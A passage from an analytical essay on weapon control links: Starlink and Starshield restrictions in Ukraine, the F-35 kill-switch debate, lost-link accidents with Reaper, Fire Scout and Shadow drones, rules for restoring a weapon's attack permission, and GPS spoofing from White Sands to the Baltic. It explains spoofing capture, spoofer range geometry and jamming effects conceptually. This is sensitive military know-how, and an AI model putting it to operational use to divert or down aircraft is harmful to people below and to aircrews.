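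The evidence that the cut-off helped Ukraine retake territory is suggestive at best. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that Ukrainian forces liberated 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, a figure Kyiv had not officially confirmed. The Counteroffensive's *How Elon’s satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, thought the counterattack may have exploited the blackout. But OSW dates the start of the attack to 8 and 9 February and notes that some Ukrainian sources disputed the early gains. On 10 February, Russia's internet censor also ordered a slowdown of Telegram, the messaging app many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video. The authorities postponed the slowdown in the war zone, so it may not explain much, but it makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable.

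Rubikon used to name the places it hit when it posted its videos. Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted* reports that the unit abruptly stopped naming them after 4 February. It may have lost the ability to strike deep in the rear and not wanted to advertise that, or it may simply have tightened its security. A count of Starlink-steered strikes before and after the cut-off would settle the question, but none of these accounts includes one.

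### How Russian forces adapted

Russia quickly turned to substitutes for Starlink. By 9 February, according to Beskrestnov, it was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front and making more use of mesh networks, in which drones and ground stations relay one another's signals.

Neither fully replaces Starlink for steering a drone. Satellites like Yamal are geostationary, which means they hang about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A picture has to travel up and down again to reach the operator, and his command has to make the same trip back, some 144,000 kilometres in all. At the speed of light that takes:

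$$\frac{144{,}000\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}} \approx 0.48\ \text{s}$$

A drone flying at 150 km/h covers about 20 metres in that time, not counting equipment delay. That distance matters if the target is a lorry, but not much if it is a warehouse. Starlink's satellites are only about 550 kilometres up, so the same trip adds less than a hundredth of a second.

Russia's better answer is Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites. Kirichenko (2026), in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying*, reported in October that the network was small and partly broken, according to analysts, but was already steering Russian drones over the front. Ukrainian military intelligence said in early November that Russia was using it for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).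 So the February cut-off temporarily deprived Russia of a capability and gave it a strong reason to build a network that SpaceX cannot switch off.

### The same limit on Ukrainian drones

On the night of 13 to 14 October, Ukraine's Starshield terminals began losing their connections on fast-moving drones. Accounts of the initial speed threshold range from about 60 to 161 km/h, and it later settled at 160 km/h.

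| Date in 2026 | Terminals affected | Speed at which the link failed | Explanations offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late January | Ordinary Starlink in Ukraine | About 75–90 km/h | Stopping Russian drones |
| From 14 October | Ukraine's Starshield | Varied, then 160 km/h | A White House order, according to officials who spoke to Reuters; a "technical malfunction", according to the White House |
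| 24 October | Ukraine's Starshield | Stable above 400 km/h | Talks between Kyiv and Washington, according to Ukraine |
| From about 12 November | Ukraine's Starshield | About 160 km/h | SpaceX denied any change |

Under the October restriction, at least three units regularly lost contact at 75 km/h, they told a Ukrainian charity that supplies drones, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). That is roughly the limit SpaceX had set against Russian drones in January, so some Ukrainian accounts had apparently lost their exemption from it. The charity's technology chief, Kirill Lyukov, suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software glitch.

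A speed cap of 160 km/h can make a drone useless even though it can still fly. ABC News' *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit* (2026) reported that Ukraine uses Starshield to control interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, which fly at more than 400 km/h. An interceptor limited to 160 km/h falls four kilometres further behind every minute. Attack drones could still reach their targets, but *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) found that some of the most-used models had to fly at half their former speed. At that speed, a 200-kilometre flight takes 75 minutes instead of under 40, which gives Russian gunners twice as long to shoot.

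It is still unclear who ordered the cap. i24NEWS's *White House behind Starshield speed limit over Ukraine* (2026) cited officials who said Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service for Ukraine needed to be slowed. President Trump said it wasn't him and he didn't think it was Musk. On 24 October, after Ukraine had announced that full speed was back, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of civilian Starlink by using it for lethal strikes and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". He said the US government controlled any changes to Starshield, the military service. KSL's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* adds that Vice President Vance hinted at coordination between Musk and the White House, while the secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved. Musk's admission therefore explains a limit on the civilian service but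 not the one on Starshield.

The limit returned in November. Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, reported a Ukrainian official's claim that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, along with SpaceX's denial. The figure is hard to reconcile with what soldiers told Cook, which was that the limits slowed them down and made their work harder, so it may refer to one kind of mission. Two military sources told Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, that by 27 November commanders were cancelling some strikes and losing very large numbers of drones on others. One source said the limit existed only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine.

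If that is right, the network in effect determines where Ukraine can attack. An ordinary jammer affects both armies, whereas a provider can restrict service by user, speed and location. A fault that stops at the edge of occupied territory sounds unlikely, but SpaceX already turns service on and off by area, so a wrong setting could cause one.

Nobody outside Ukraine's chain of command steered a Ukrainian drone during these events. The provider could stop or limit the drones, but it did not direct them.

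### The outage of July 2025

A supplier can also cut off service by accident. On 24 July 2025 Starlink went down across much of the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a failure in the internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that service was out along the entire front. Crews flew combat missions without video feeds and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system gathers video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that commanding units through cloud services was a huge risk and argued for local links that do not need the internet.

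Nobody has shown that the outage was deliberate. But in the first minutes, a crew at the front cannot tell a software fault from a political decision, because the link drops without explanation. The drone's lost-link behaviour then determines what it does.

### The F-35 "kill switch"

European governments had begun to worry about their own suppliers a few months earlier. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, a spokesman for the German defence-electronics firm Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a "kill switch" in the American F-35 fighter was more than a rumour, but he offered no proof. Many European air forces fly the F-35 or have ordered it.

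Defence officials promptly denied this. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said the F-35 has no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said it is not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry denied that another country could block Swiss jets remotely. No public evidence contradicts these statements.

The denials are narrow, however, because an F-35 also needs spare parts, software updates and mission data files, which describe the radars and missiles of possible enemies so that the aircraft can recognise them. The United States controls much of that supply. If the supply stopped, the jets would still take off the next morning, but over the following weeks and months more of them would stay on the ground, and those that flew would be less able to recognise threats. Rasmus Jarlov, a Danish member of parliament who had helped to choose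 the F-35, said that he did not know whether a kill switch existed, but that withholding parts would have the same effect. He regretted the purchase, but Denmark announced an order for 16 more that October.

An air force that loses its supplier has time to negotiate, borrow parts or fly less, but losing a satellite link affects a drone immediately.

### Provider control or sovereign control

The February 2026 cut-off is the best argument for letting a provider control who can use its network. SpaceX ran the whole network, so within days of being asked it could find and disconnect terminals scattered through Russian-held territory, which no ministry in Kyiv could have done. The same power would help against captured weapons, since a supplier can refuse them service. A private network may also be the only good one available. Russia has spent decades and hundreds of billions of roubles on a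 military command system that, according to Kolomychenko, still does not fully work.

Musk also makes the moral argument that a civilian service should not be used to kill people. A company is entitled to set such terms, but SpaceX had supported Ukraine's drone war for years. Changing the terms, or how strictly it enforces them, in the middle of a campaign endangers soldiers who had planned around the old practice.

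The case for sovereign control is that the provider has its own interests and answers to a government that has interests too. The precedents go back to 2022, when Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Crimea with sea drones. Euromaidan Press writes that Musk cut off access. His biographer Walter Isaacson first told the story that way, but later corrected it to say that the service had never been on there and Musk declined to turn it on. In both versions, a businessman decided whether an attack could go ahead. The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers, and a presidential memorandum contains a clause on vendors that disable systems.

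Sovereign control doesn't guarantee reliable service either. Russia's own censor slowed Telegram while Russian troops were relying on it. A national network also has to be good enough to use, and a country that gives up a better foreign link out of caution loses its advantages immediately to avoid losing them later. Giving up Starlink would have been a terrible choice for Ukraine in 2022, but by November 2026 the arguments for and against looked more evenly balanced.

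A reasonable arrangement would let a supplier carry the orders, but not as the only carrier, and would leave the keys that authenticate them with the weapon's owner. The weapon would also need enough autonomy to take an action its commander has approved when every link fails. These measures cost money. Ukraine looked into a separate Starshield package for aircraft, which has no speed limit but a much higher price, and it would still have depended on the same supplier. A second supplier helps most if it answers to a different government, because one decision in Washington could cut off two American networks at once. *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026) reproduces a post saying that Ukraine has begun using an Israeli satellite system for strikes on Russian oil refineries, where Starlink has never been available to it, and may be able to change a drone's target in flight.

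## The Reaper its own side shot down, and what a weapon should do when cut off

When every link fails, a weapon falls back on its lost-link behaviour, which can also fail. In the two best-known American cases, the aircraft flew off in a direction nobody had chosen, apparently without enemy interference.

### The shoot-down over northern Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009 a pilot at a base in the United States lost the satellite link to an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Reaper is a propeller-driven drone with a 20-metre wingspan that can carry Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. The pilot tried repeatedly to regain control and failed. The drone kept flying towards Tajikistan, and as a last resort commanders sent an F-15E fighter after it. Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area, and the fighter's missile destroyed the drone's engine. The satellite link then came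 back, too late to save the aircraft, so the controllers steered it into a mountainside. Chivers, Gall and colleagues gave the fullest account in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, published in The New York Times the following July and based on military documents that WikiLeaks had released.

The U.S. Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, confirms the date, the loss of "positive control", the course out of Afghan airspace and the shoot-down, and says there were no reports of injuries to civilians. It does not mention that the link returned. That detail comes from the leaked documents, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* repeats it without adding a second source.

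Spokesman Frank Hartnett told Smithsonian magazine (*Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*) that the order to fire came only after "exhausting all options" for regaining control. The decision looks right even though the link came back minutes later, because nobody could have counted on that, and the alternative was to let an uncontrolled armed aircraft cross a border and come down wherever its fuel ran out.

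The reason the Reaper stopped responding is less clear. Hartnett declined to speculate about the cause when Harwood asked him for *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*. The Air Force promised a board of investigation, but its findings do not appear to be public. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) states, without giving a source, that the drone failed to follow its safety protocols, which would explain why it flew on instead of circling or turning back. These accounts show that the Air Force lost control of the drone, but none mentions an intruder or gives any reason to think someone else took control.

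The Air Force could still stop the drone because it had a fighter within reach. An army that launches thousands of small drones a day has no such backup for each one.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

Less than a year later the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, on a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the link failed on 2 August, about 75 minutes after take-off. The Fire Scout's software should have brought it back to base, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington, DC.

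The helicopter flew 37 kilometres. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said that contact was lost for about 20 minutes and that the helicopter was about 64 kilometres from Washington. At its average speed over those 20 minutes, it would have needed about another 35 minutes to reach the city.

Admiral James Winnefeld, who was responsible for defending North American airspace, watched from his operations centre. In CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down* he said he could let the drone helicopter fly over the capital, let it run out of fuel and hope it hit a farmer's field, or shoot it down and risk hitting people below. Fighters were about to launch when the operators switched to a different ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter.

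The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register, relaying a report in *Aviation Week*, said a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, causing the helicopter to abandon the routine and fly on. This account is second-hand, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, later noted that the Navy was still refusing to release its investigation report.

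The routine had worked in a test. BATTLESPACE Updates' *NEWS IN BRIEF* (2003) carried the manufacturer's announcement that, after testers deliberately cut its links, an earlier Fire Scout had flown to a set spot, landed at an airfield near Patuxent River and shut itself down. But a complete loss of contact is easier for the software to handle than a partial one. Real links often fail only partly, with a few messages still getting through, and switching off the transmitter doesn't test how the aircraft handles that.

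More than a quarter of the worst American military drone crashes involved a lost or disrupted link between crew and aircraft, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation.

### Six possible lost-link behaviours

*UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a study by George Mason University graduate students for the research organisation MITRE, reported that drones had no standard response to a lost link. Manufacturers and operators used different procedures, so air traffic controllers had trouble predicting where a drone would go after losing contact. The problem is harder for armed drones, because an enemy can cut the link and will learn from experience how the drone responds.

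| Behaviour | What it protects | What it endangers | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The weapon, and people near the target | The launch crew, and troops who needed the strike | A defence that costs no ammunition |
| Loiter | The chance to resume under control | The weapon, which burns fuel on a predictable path | Time to move the target or shoot the weapon down |
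| Land | People below, if the spot is empty | The weapon and its secrets | Possibly an intact weapon |
| Continue to an approved target | The mission | Anyone who has arrived since the approval | Little, except that no recall can get through |
| Choose new targets | The value of the flight | Everyone in the search area | A chance to mislead the weapon with decoys while nobody supervises it |
| Disable itself | Keys, software and data | The mission, and whoever is underneath | The destruction of a weapon by interference alone |

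One scenario shows how much the results can differ. A loitering munition is flying at 120 km/h towards a rocket launcher parked at the edge of a village. Its commander has approved the attack on the understanding that an operator will check the live video before the final dive. The link fails when the munition is 20 kilometres, or ten minutes, from the target. It can fly for another 50 minutes, and the flight home takes 30.

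If the munition returns, it harms nobody in the village, but the launcher keeps firing at the troops who requested the strike. The munition also carries a live warhead back towards its own crew, so it has to make the warhead safe on the way, and an enemy who can track it may discover where the crew is. To return, it must compute its position correctly, which false satellite signals can prevent.

Loitering makes sense if the loss of contact is likely to be brief, as it usually is in peacetime. The munition can circle for 20 minutes, about as long as the Navy took to regain control of the Fire Scout, and still get home. A jammer beside the launcher may well run longer. The munition should circle over empty ground because if gunners hit it, it will fall on whatever is below.

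Landing suits a surveillance drone better than a bomb. In the scenario, landing the bomb would leave explosives in a field near a village, where enemy engineers or children could find them. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* sets out a cautious landing plan for the Shadow, a small American surveillance drone. After 15 seconds without a link, the Shadow flies to a holding point that its crew chose before launch. It circles there for an hour, then stops its engine and comes down by parachute. Such plans can also fail. In January 2017, an Army Shadow lost contact over southern Arizona and was found ten days later in a tree in Colorado, about 970 kilometres away, according to Fortune (2017). Its normal range was 124 kilometres, and the Army did not explain what had happened.

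If the munition continues, it attacks on the strength of information that is at least ten minutes old. Suppose, purely for illustration, that launchers like this one stay in place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/30}$$

which gives 72% after ten minutes. In the other 28% of cases the munition arrives at an empty spot beside a village. A good onboard camera and recognition software could call off the attack if the launcher has gone, but they are much less likely to notice that a family has taken shelter behind it. Combining behaviours carelessly makes this worse. A munition that circles for 40 minutes and then attacks on the old approval has only a 19% chance of finding the launcher. Jamming gives the enemy little direct protection from a weapon that continues, but an enemy who moves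 the launcher and keeps jamming can leave the other side to bomb the village and take the blame.

A munition that chooses new targets might find the launcher after it has moved. It might also find a bus. If its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a launcher and it examines 300 of them, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

This behaviour is also perverse because it gives the weapon its widest freedom to attack when nobody can supervise it, and the enemy chooses when that happens.

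A munition that can disable itself protects what is inside it but is easier to lose by accident. In March 1999 a $45 million Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, was flying in California when it picked up a termination signal from a base in Nevada, where a crew was testing a transmitter for later flights. According to FlightGlobal, the two ranges did not coordinate their frequencies from day to day, and the drone's high altitude made an overlap more likely. Time reported that the drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral to the ground. The system worked as designed, but nobody had meant the signal for that aircraft. A weapon that destroys itself after a few seconds without contact would be even easier to lose. A better design would make the warhead safe early and erase the keys only when a crash or capture looks likely.

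For this mission, the munition should circle away from the village for up to 20 minutes and then return home with its warhead safe, or come down at a chosen empty spot if it cannot land. If the target were a warship alone at sea, continuing the mission would be much easier to justify. A factory default cannot take account of such differences, so the commander has to choose the behaviour for each mission before launch, as the Shadow's crew does.

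### Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable in Ukraine

Jamming is so common in Ukraine that radio-controlled drones would be nearly useless if they returned home every time the link failed. Jamming is usually worst at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low, loses its line of sight to the operator and comes close to the jammers around the target. Over open ground, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times as strong.

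Onboard terminal guidance deals with those last few hundred metres. The operator marks a target on the video while the link still works. Software on the drone then finds the marked object in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, so the drone can continue to the target without the link. This is a short version of continuing to an approved target. At 100 km/h the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, and by the formula above the launcher would still be there 99% of the time. Because the operator chose the target so recently, this is far easier to justify than a ten-minute flight with nobody watching. But without the link, the operator cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks into the picture during those 18 seconds.

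Reliable figures for how many drones have terminal guidance, or how often it hits, are hard to find. Terminal guidance is mostly software, so it is difficult to count from wreckage or photographs, and the people who publish success rates often sell the product. The evidence that Russia has gone beyond terminal guidance is better. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts she cites think Russia is using daytime attacks by jet-powered drones to train and calibrate such systems. This evidence doesn't show how often the software picks the right target.

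Fibre-optic control takes the opposite approach and preserves the link, so a person can watch until impact. Adoption has been fast. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that Ukraine's National Guard now uses fibre for 70% of its drones, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the figure does not measure how often the drones hit their targets. Still, the increase suggests that fibre helps, because units under fire had every reason to drop it if it did not.

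Romaniak and Levus write in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments* that fibre is currently the most reliable protection against electronic warfare, but that it keeps operators near the front. Longer cables may ease that. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company is selling reels of up to 100 kilometres on the Russian market, but this does not prove that a drone can carry that much cable and a useful warhead the full distance. A cable can also snag or break, which leaves the designer with the same six choices as before.

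A third approach is to shorten the radio path. The Ukrainian drone trainer in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described growing use of uncrewed "motherships" for small attack drones, and a constant contest in which operators look for momentary gaps in the jamming.

Romaniak and Levus propose software for supply robots that shifts between remote control, shared control and full autonomy as the link gets worse. In simulated jamming, it cut the share of lost or expired commands from 45% to 8%, and the time to restore control after an interruption from 3–5 seconds to under one. But the system it was compared with was easy to beat, because it kept sending full video over a failing link, and the simulation left out much of how radio behaves in combat. Quick recovery is useful for a supply robot, but restoring a weapon's permission to attack that quickly may be dangerous.

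### What should restore a lost permission

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, made that argument in 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute. He starts from a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. When the link drops or the navigation becomes unreliable, a well-designed weapon narrows that set and may lose its permission to engage. If the software simply reverses those restrictions when conditions improve, the weapon regains full permission at the first clean position update or brief return of the link, and an enemy who controls the interference can influence when that happens.

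His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Engineers use the same idea, hysteresis, in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it does not switch constantly around 20. Without hysteresis, a weapon could switch rapidly between being allowed to attack and not being allowed to.

Oktenli sets out a four-part process. Designers first define the conditions for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking. They then make the weapon lose permissions immediately but regain them only on sustained evidence, since one clean video frame should not cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones. They tie each restored permission to the evidence behind it, so the permission lapses if the target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the weapon acts. Finally, red teams attack the recovery step and record what the weapon was allowed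 to do at each moment.

A small calculation shows what the waiting achieves. Suppose the weapon checks its evidence once a second, and interference leaves each reading clean with a probability of one half. A single clean reading arrives after two seconds on average. The average wait for *n* clean readings in a row is

$$2^{n+1} - 2 \ \text{seconds}$$

For 30 readings, that is about 68 years. But the calculation assumes that the interference is random. An enemy who understands the rule can satisfy it by not interfering for half a minute. A waiting period therefore protects much less against a deliberate enemy than against random noise. For a dangerous permission, the weapon also needs evidence that the enemy does not control. Oktenli allows for this by listing independent corroboration and fresh operator input alongside persistence. Fresh input helps only if the weapon authenticates it, with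 a tag and counter like those described earlier.

The accidents support him better than his own article, which contains no test results. If the second-hand account of the Fire Scout is right, the helicopter accepted one message as proof that contact was back. A Predator crash in March 2016 shows that people can misjudge recovery too. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED*, the crew regained control of the drone after a fault, but nothing at the ground station showed it. The U.S. Air Force investigators wrote that the crew thought the Predator was flying its emergency mission, when it was being "commanded in the blind". The throttle was at idle, and the drone descended until it hit the ground. The Predator would have been safer continuing its emergency mission until the crew had deliberately taken back control and seen confirmation that they had it.

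The military case for continuing the mission is also strong. An earlier article from the same institute, published in 2025, argued that uncrewed systems need a version of commander's intent, the statement of purpose that lets soldiers keep acting sensibly when orders stop arriving. A platoon that loses radio contact does not abandon its mission. If weapons turn back whenever they lose contact, the enemy will jam continuously to keep them away from whatever it most wants to protect, and troops under rocket fire would die as a result.

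Oktenli replies that letting a weapon keep its full authority when its evidence is bad does not defeat the jamming, and only "converts uncertainty into permission". He would remove only the permissions whose basis has failed. The weapon might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or move to a better position, and even attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors give consistent readings. He would also set different rules for a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack than for a loitering munition near civilians. This answers part of the objection, but a weapon that follows a launcher without attacking it does not stop the rockets, and the longer the required wait, the less jamming an enemy needs to keep the weapon restricted. The rule therefore gives the enemy some sanctuary, which is worth accepting near a village but probably not in an empty sea.

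Both sides want the commander to set the limits in advance, so they are closer than they first appear. The Pentagon's directive already requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits to break off or request input from an operator, but Oktenli points out that testers have no explicit standard for tracking how a weapon's permissions change over time.

In the scenario, the munition has been circling for twelve minutes when it gets a clean position fix, its camera picks up something shaped like the launcher, and the link works for three seconds. If regaining these signals automatically lifted the restrictions triggered by losing them, the munition would attack. Under a rule suited to a target near civilians, it keeps circling until an operator has seen a current picture of the village and sent a new, authenticated approval. The operator has eight minutes to do this before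 the munition must turn for home. If that is not long enough, it returns without attacking the launcher.

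## False satellite signals: White Sands in 2012 and the Baltic in 2026

The munition in that scenario regained a clean position fix before an operator could approve anything, but an enemy can also supply false fixes that look clean. *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026), a European Space Agency report on a yearly interference test, explains the danger using the blue dot on a phone's map. Jamming makes the dot disappear, which the user notices, while spoofing leaves it on the map in the wrong place.

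### Why a receiver accepts a false signal

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from timing. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own place in orbit, and the receiver calculates its distance *d* from how long the signal took to arrive:

$$d = c\,(t_{\text{received}} - t_{\text{sent}})$$

Here *c* is the speed of light. A receiver can calculate its latitude, longitude, height and the error of its cheap clock from four satellites' signals. A mistake of one ten-thousandth of a second in the travel time changes the calculated distance by 30 kilometres.

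The satellites are some 20,000 kilometres away and their signals arrive very faint, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. The civil signals also follow a published format, so that anyone can build a receiver. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* points out that civil GPS has neither encryption nor authentication. A basic receiver therefore has no cryptographic way to tell a good imitation from the real signal.

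Authenticating the commander's orders does not help with this, as the earlier example of a patrol over the wrong water showed. Suppose a commander sends a drone a genuine order to hover at point *p*, and false signals add an error *e* to the position the drone computes. The autopilot moves the drone until its computed position equals *p*, which leaves the drone itself at

$$p_{\text{actual}} = p - e$$

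If the error places the drone 100 metres too far east, it flies 100 metres west and reports that it is on station.

### The White Sands test

In June 2012, University of Texas researchers tried using false GPS signals on a flying drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). Six months earlier, Iran had claimed, without proof, to have captured an American RQ-170 drone by spoofing. Congress had since ordered a plan to let civilian drones into American airspace by 2015.

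The target was the university's Hornet Mini, a 4.5-kilogram helicopter about a metre and a half long that resembled the drones police forces used. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) gives its distance from the transmitter as 620 metres, but the university's announcement gave it as about a kilometre.

The drone was hovering about 18 metres above a sandy basin when the false signals began. Its computed position moved away from its assigned hover point, so the autopilot flew the opposite way to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control. In the last three demonstrations, the researchers made it descend.

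False GPS signals made the Hornet Mini descend even though it measured its height with an altimeter and did not use the height its GPS receiver reported. Its software still used the vertical speed from GPS when it estimated height. The drone also had a compass and motion sensors, but its sensors did not prevent the descent because the software blended their readings with the false ones. Extra sensors help against spoofing only if the software can detect that one of them disagrees with the rest and stop using it.

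The demonstration was limited to civil signals and a drone hovering in a known place. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, adds that the testers had switched off a mode that let the Hornet Mini fly without GPS, and describes the target as unprotected and the conditions as ideal. Shepard and colleagues wrote that the drone was in its "as sold" configuration. Both accounts can be true if switching off a mode does not count as altering the drone. The test showed what happens to a drone that relies on GPS, but not whether the GPS-free mode would have protected it.

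Humphreys told Congress that military drones were not at risk because their GPS is heavily encrypted, according to Fox News' *Congress hears warnings about drones in US skies*. That is true only of drones that receive the encrypted signals and never fall back on civil ones.

### How far capture amounts to control

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, worked out what a spoofer can do after a drone's receiver has accepted the false signals. They call the drone captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and velocity. The attacker must still use those false estimates to control the aircraft's flight.

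Their analysis and simulations suggest that a captured drone might fly far from its planned route without raising any alarm. The field test achieved less. They describe "rudimentary control" of a helicopter drone, which then developed navigation errors it could not recover from and crashed.

Shepard and colleagues had explained the difficulty two years earlier. Once the false signals take over, the autopilot can no longer correct its own errors, so the attacker must correct them. To do this, the attacker must know the drone's true location to within metres at every moment, predict how its autopilot will react and guess its intended destination. They concluded that making a drone crash is not difficult but controlling it finely certainly is. The university had announced a follow-up on a moving drone ten kilometres away, but the 2014 paper relies on receiver tests and simulation for moving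 targets.

An attacker who only wants a drone to miss its target or come down in the wrong country does not need this precision.

### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace

By 2026 Ukraine was sending long-range attack drones against Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports that Russia's Baltic ports handle nearly 40% of its oil and gas exports. The drones' route runs close to the Baltic states and Finland, all NATO members. In March Ukrainian drones came down in all three Baltic states, and one hit a power plant's chimney.

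On 7 May two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and hit an oil depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that they damaged four empty tanks and hurt nobody. Latvian officials first said the armed forces had held their fire because they could not guarantee the safety of people below. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said that drones must be shot down. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, said Sprūds had lost her trust, and he resigned on 10 May.

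Hallam (2026), in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, reports that Siliņa soon resigned too, after losing a coalition partner and with it her majority. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, had meanwhile confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. The two drones helped to bring down Latvia's government, although neither had been aimed at the country.

None of these accounts explains why drones on their way to Russia, quite possibly to attack oil facilities, hit an oil depot in Latvia. It may have been chance. A more worrying possibility is that the drones had cameras programmed to look for storage tanks. The software could then have recognised the Latvian tanks as the right type of target and guided the drones precisely onto them.

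Around noon on 19 May another drone entered south-eastern Estonia from Russia, and a Romanian F-16 on NATO's air-policing mission destroyed it with a single missile. NATO told Reuters that this was the first missile the mission had fired in defence of the alliance in 22 years of patrols. Estonia's military said the incident happened during heavy Russian electronic warfare, "including GPS spoofing and jamming". The next day a drone approached Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. Members of parliament went to an underground shelter and the airport closed.

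### Lithuania's count of transmitters

On 26 May, Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had increased the number of spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He said they could falsify GPS signals up to 450 kilometres away. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he did not explain how that range was measured.

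Independent research supports the location. C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, reports that a team from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced Baltic interference to two places on the Kaliningrad coast, near Okunevo and Baltiysk, both beside known Russian electronic-warfare units. The two sites could hold 36 antennas, but the tracing does not confirm that number.

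Geometry makes the 450 kilometres plausible, though mostly for aircraft at high altitude. Navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides low-flying aircraft from distant ground transmitters. Allowing for a slight bending of radio waves in the air, and with heights in metres, the limit is about

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{aircraft}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{antenna}}}\right)\ \text{km}$$

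With an antenna 100 metres up, this gives 451 kilometres for an airliner at 10,000 metres but only 133 kilometres for a drone at 500 metres.

Rēzekne is roughly 500 kilometres from the two coastal sites. If the drones that hit the depot flew low, as attack drones usually do, the Kaliningrad transmitters almost certainly did not divert them. Transmitters in mainland Russia, near the ports and along the route, are a more likely cause, and Lithuania's figure does not include them. The rise from three to 36 may therefore explain very little of what happened in Latvia and Estonia, although news reports often mention it alongside the stray drones as if the two were linked.

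### Jamming, spoofing and steering

The public argument mixes up three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | What would prove it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia jams the drones | They lose their position and drift | Flight logs with missing fixes | Estonia's military reported jamming on 19 May |
| Russia spoofs the drones | They compute a false position and correct for it | Logs in which satellite fixes contradict the motion sensors | Estonia's military reported spoofing too, and Lithuania counts spoofing antennas |
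| Russia steers the drones into chosen countries | It picks false positions that will send them there | Logs from several drones showing errors that fit their routes, or Russian orders | Ukraine says it has intelligence but has not published it |

Jamming alone could explain how a drone ended up 40 kilometres inside Latvia. If a drone keeps its compass heading but cannot measure its sideways drift, a crosswind of 20 km/h will carry it that far off course in two hours.

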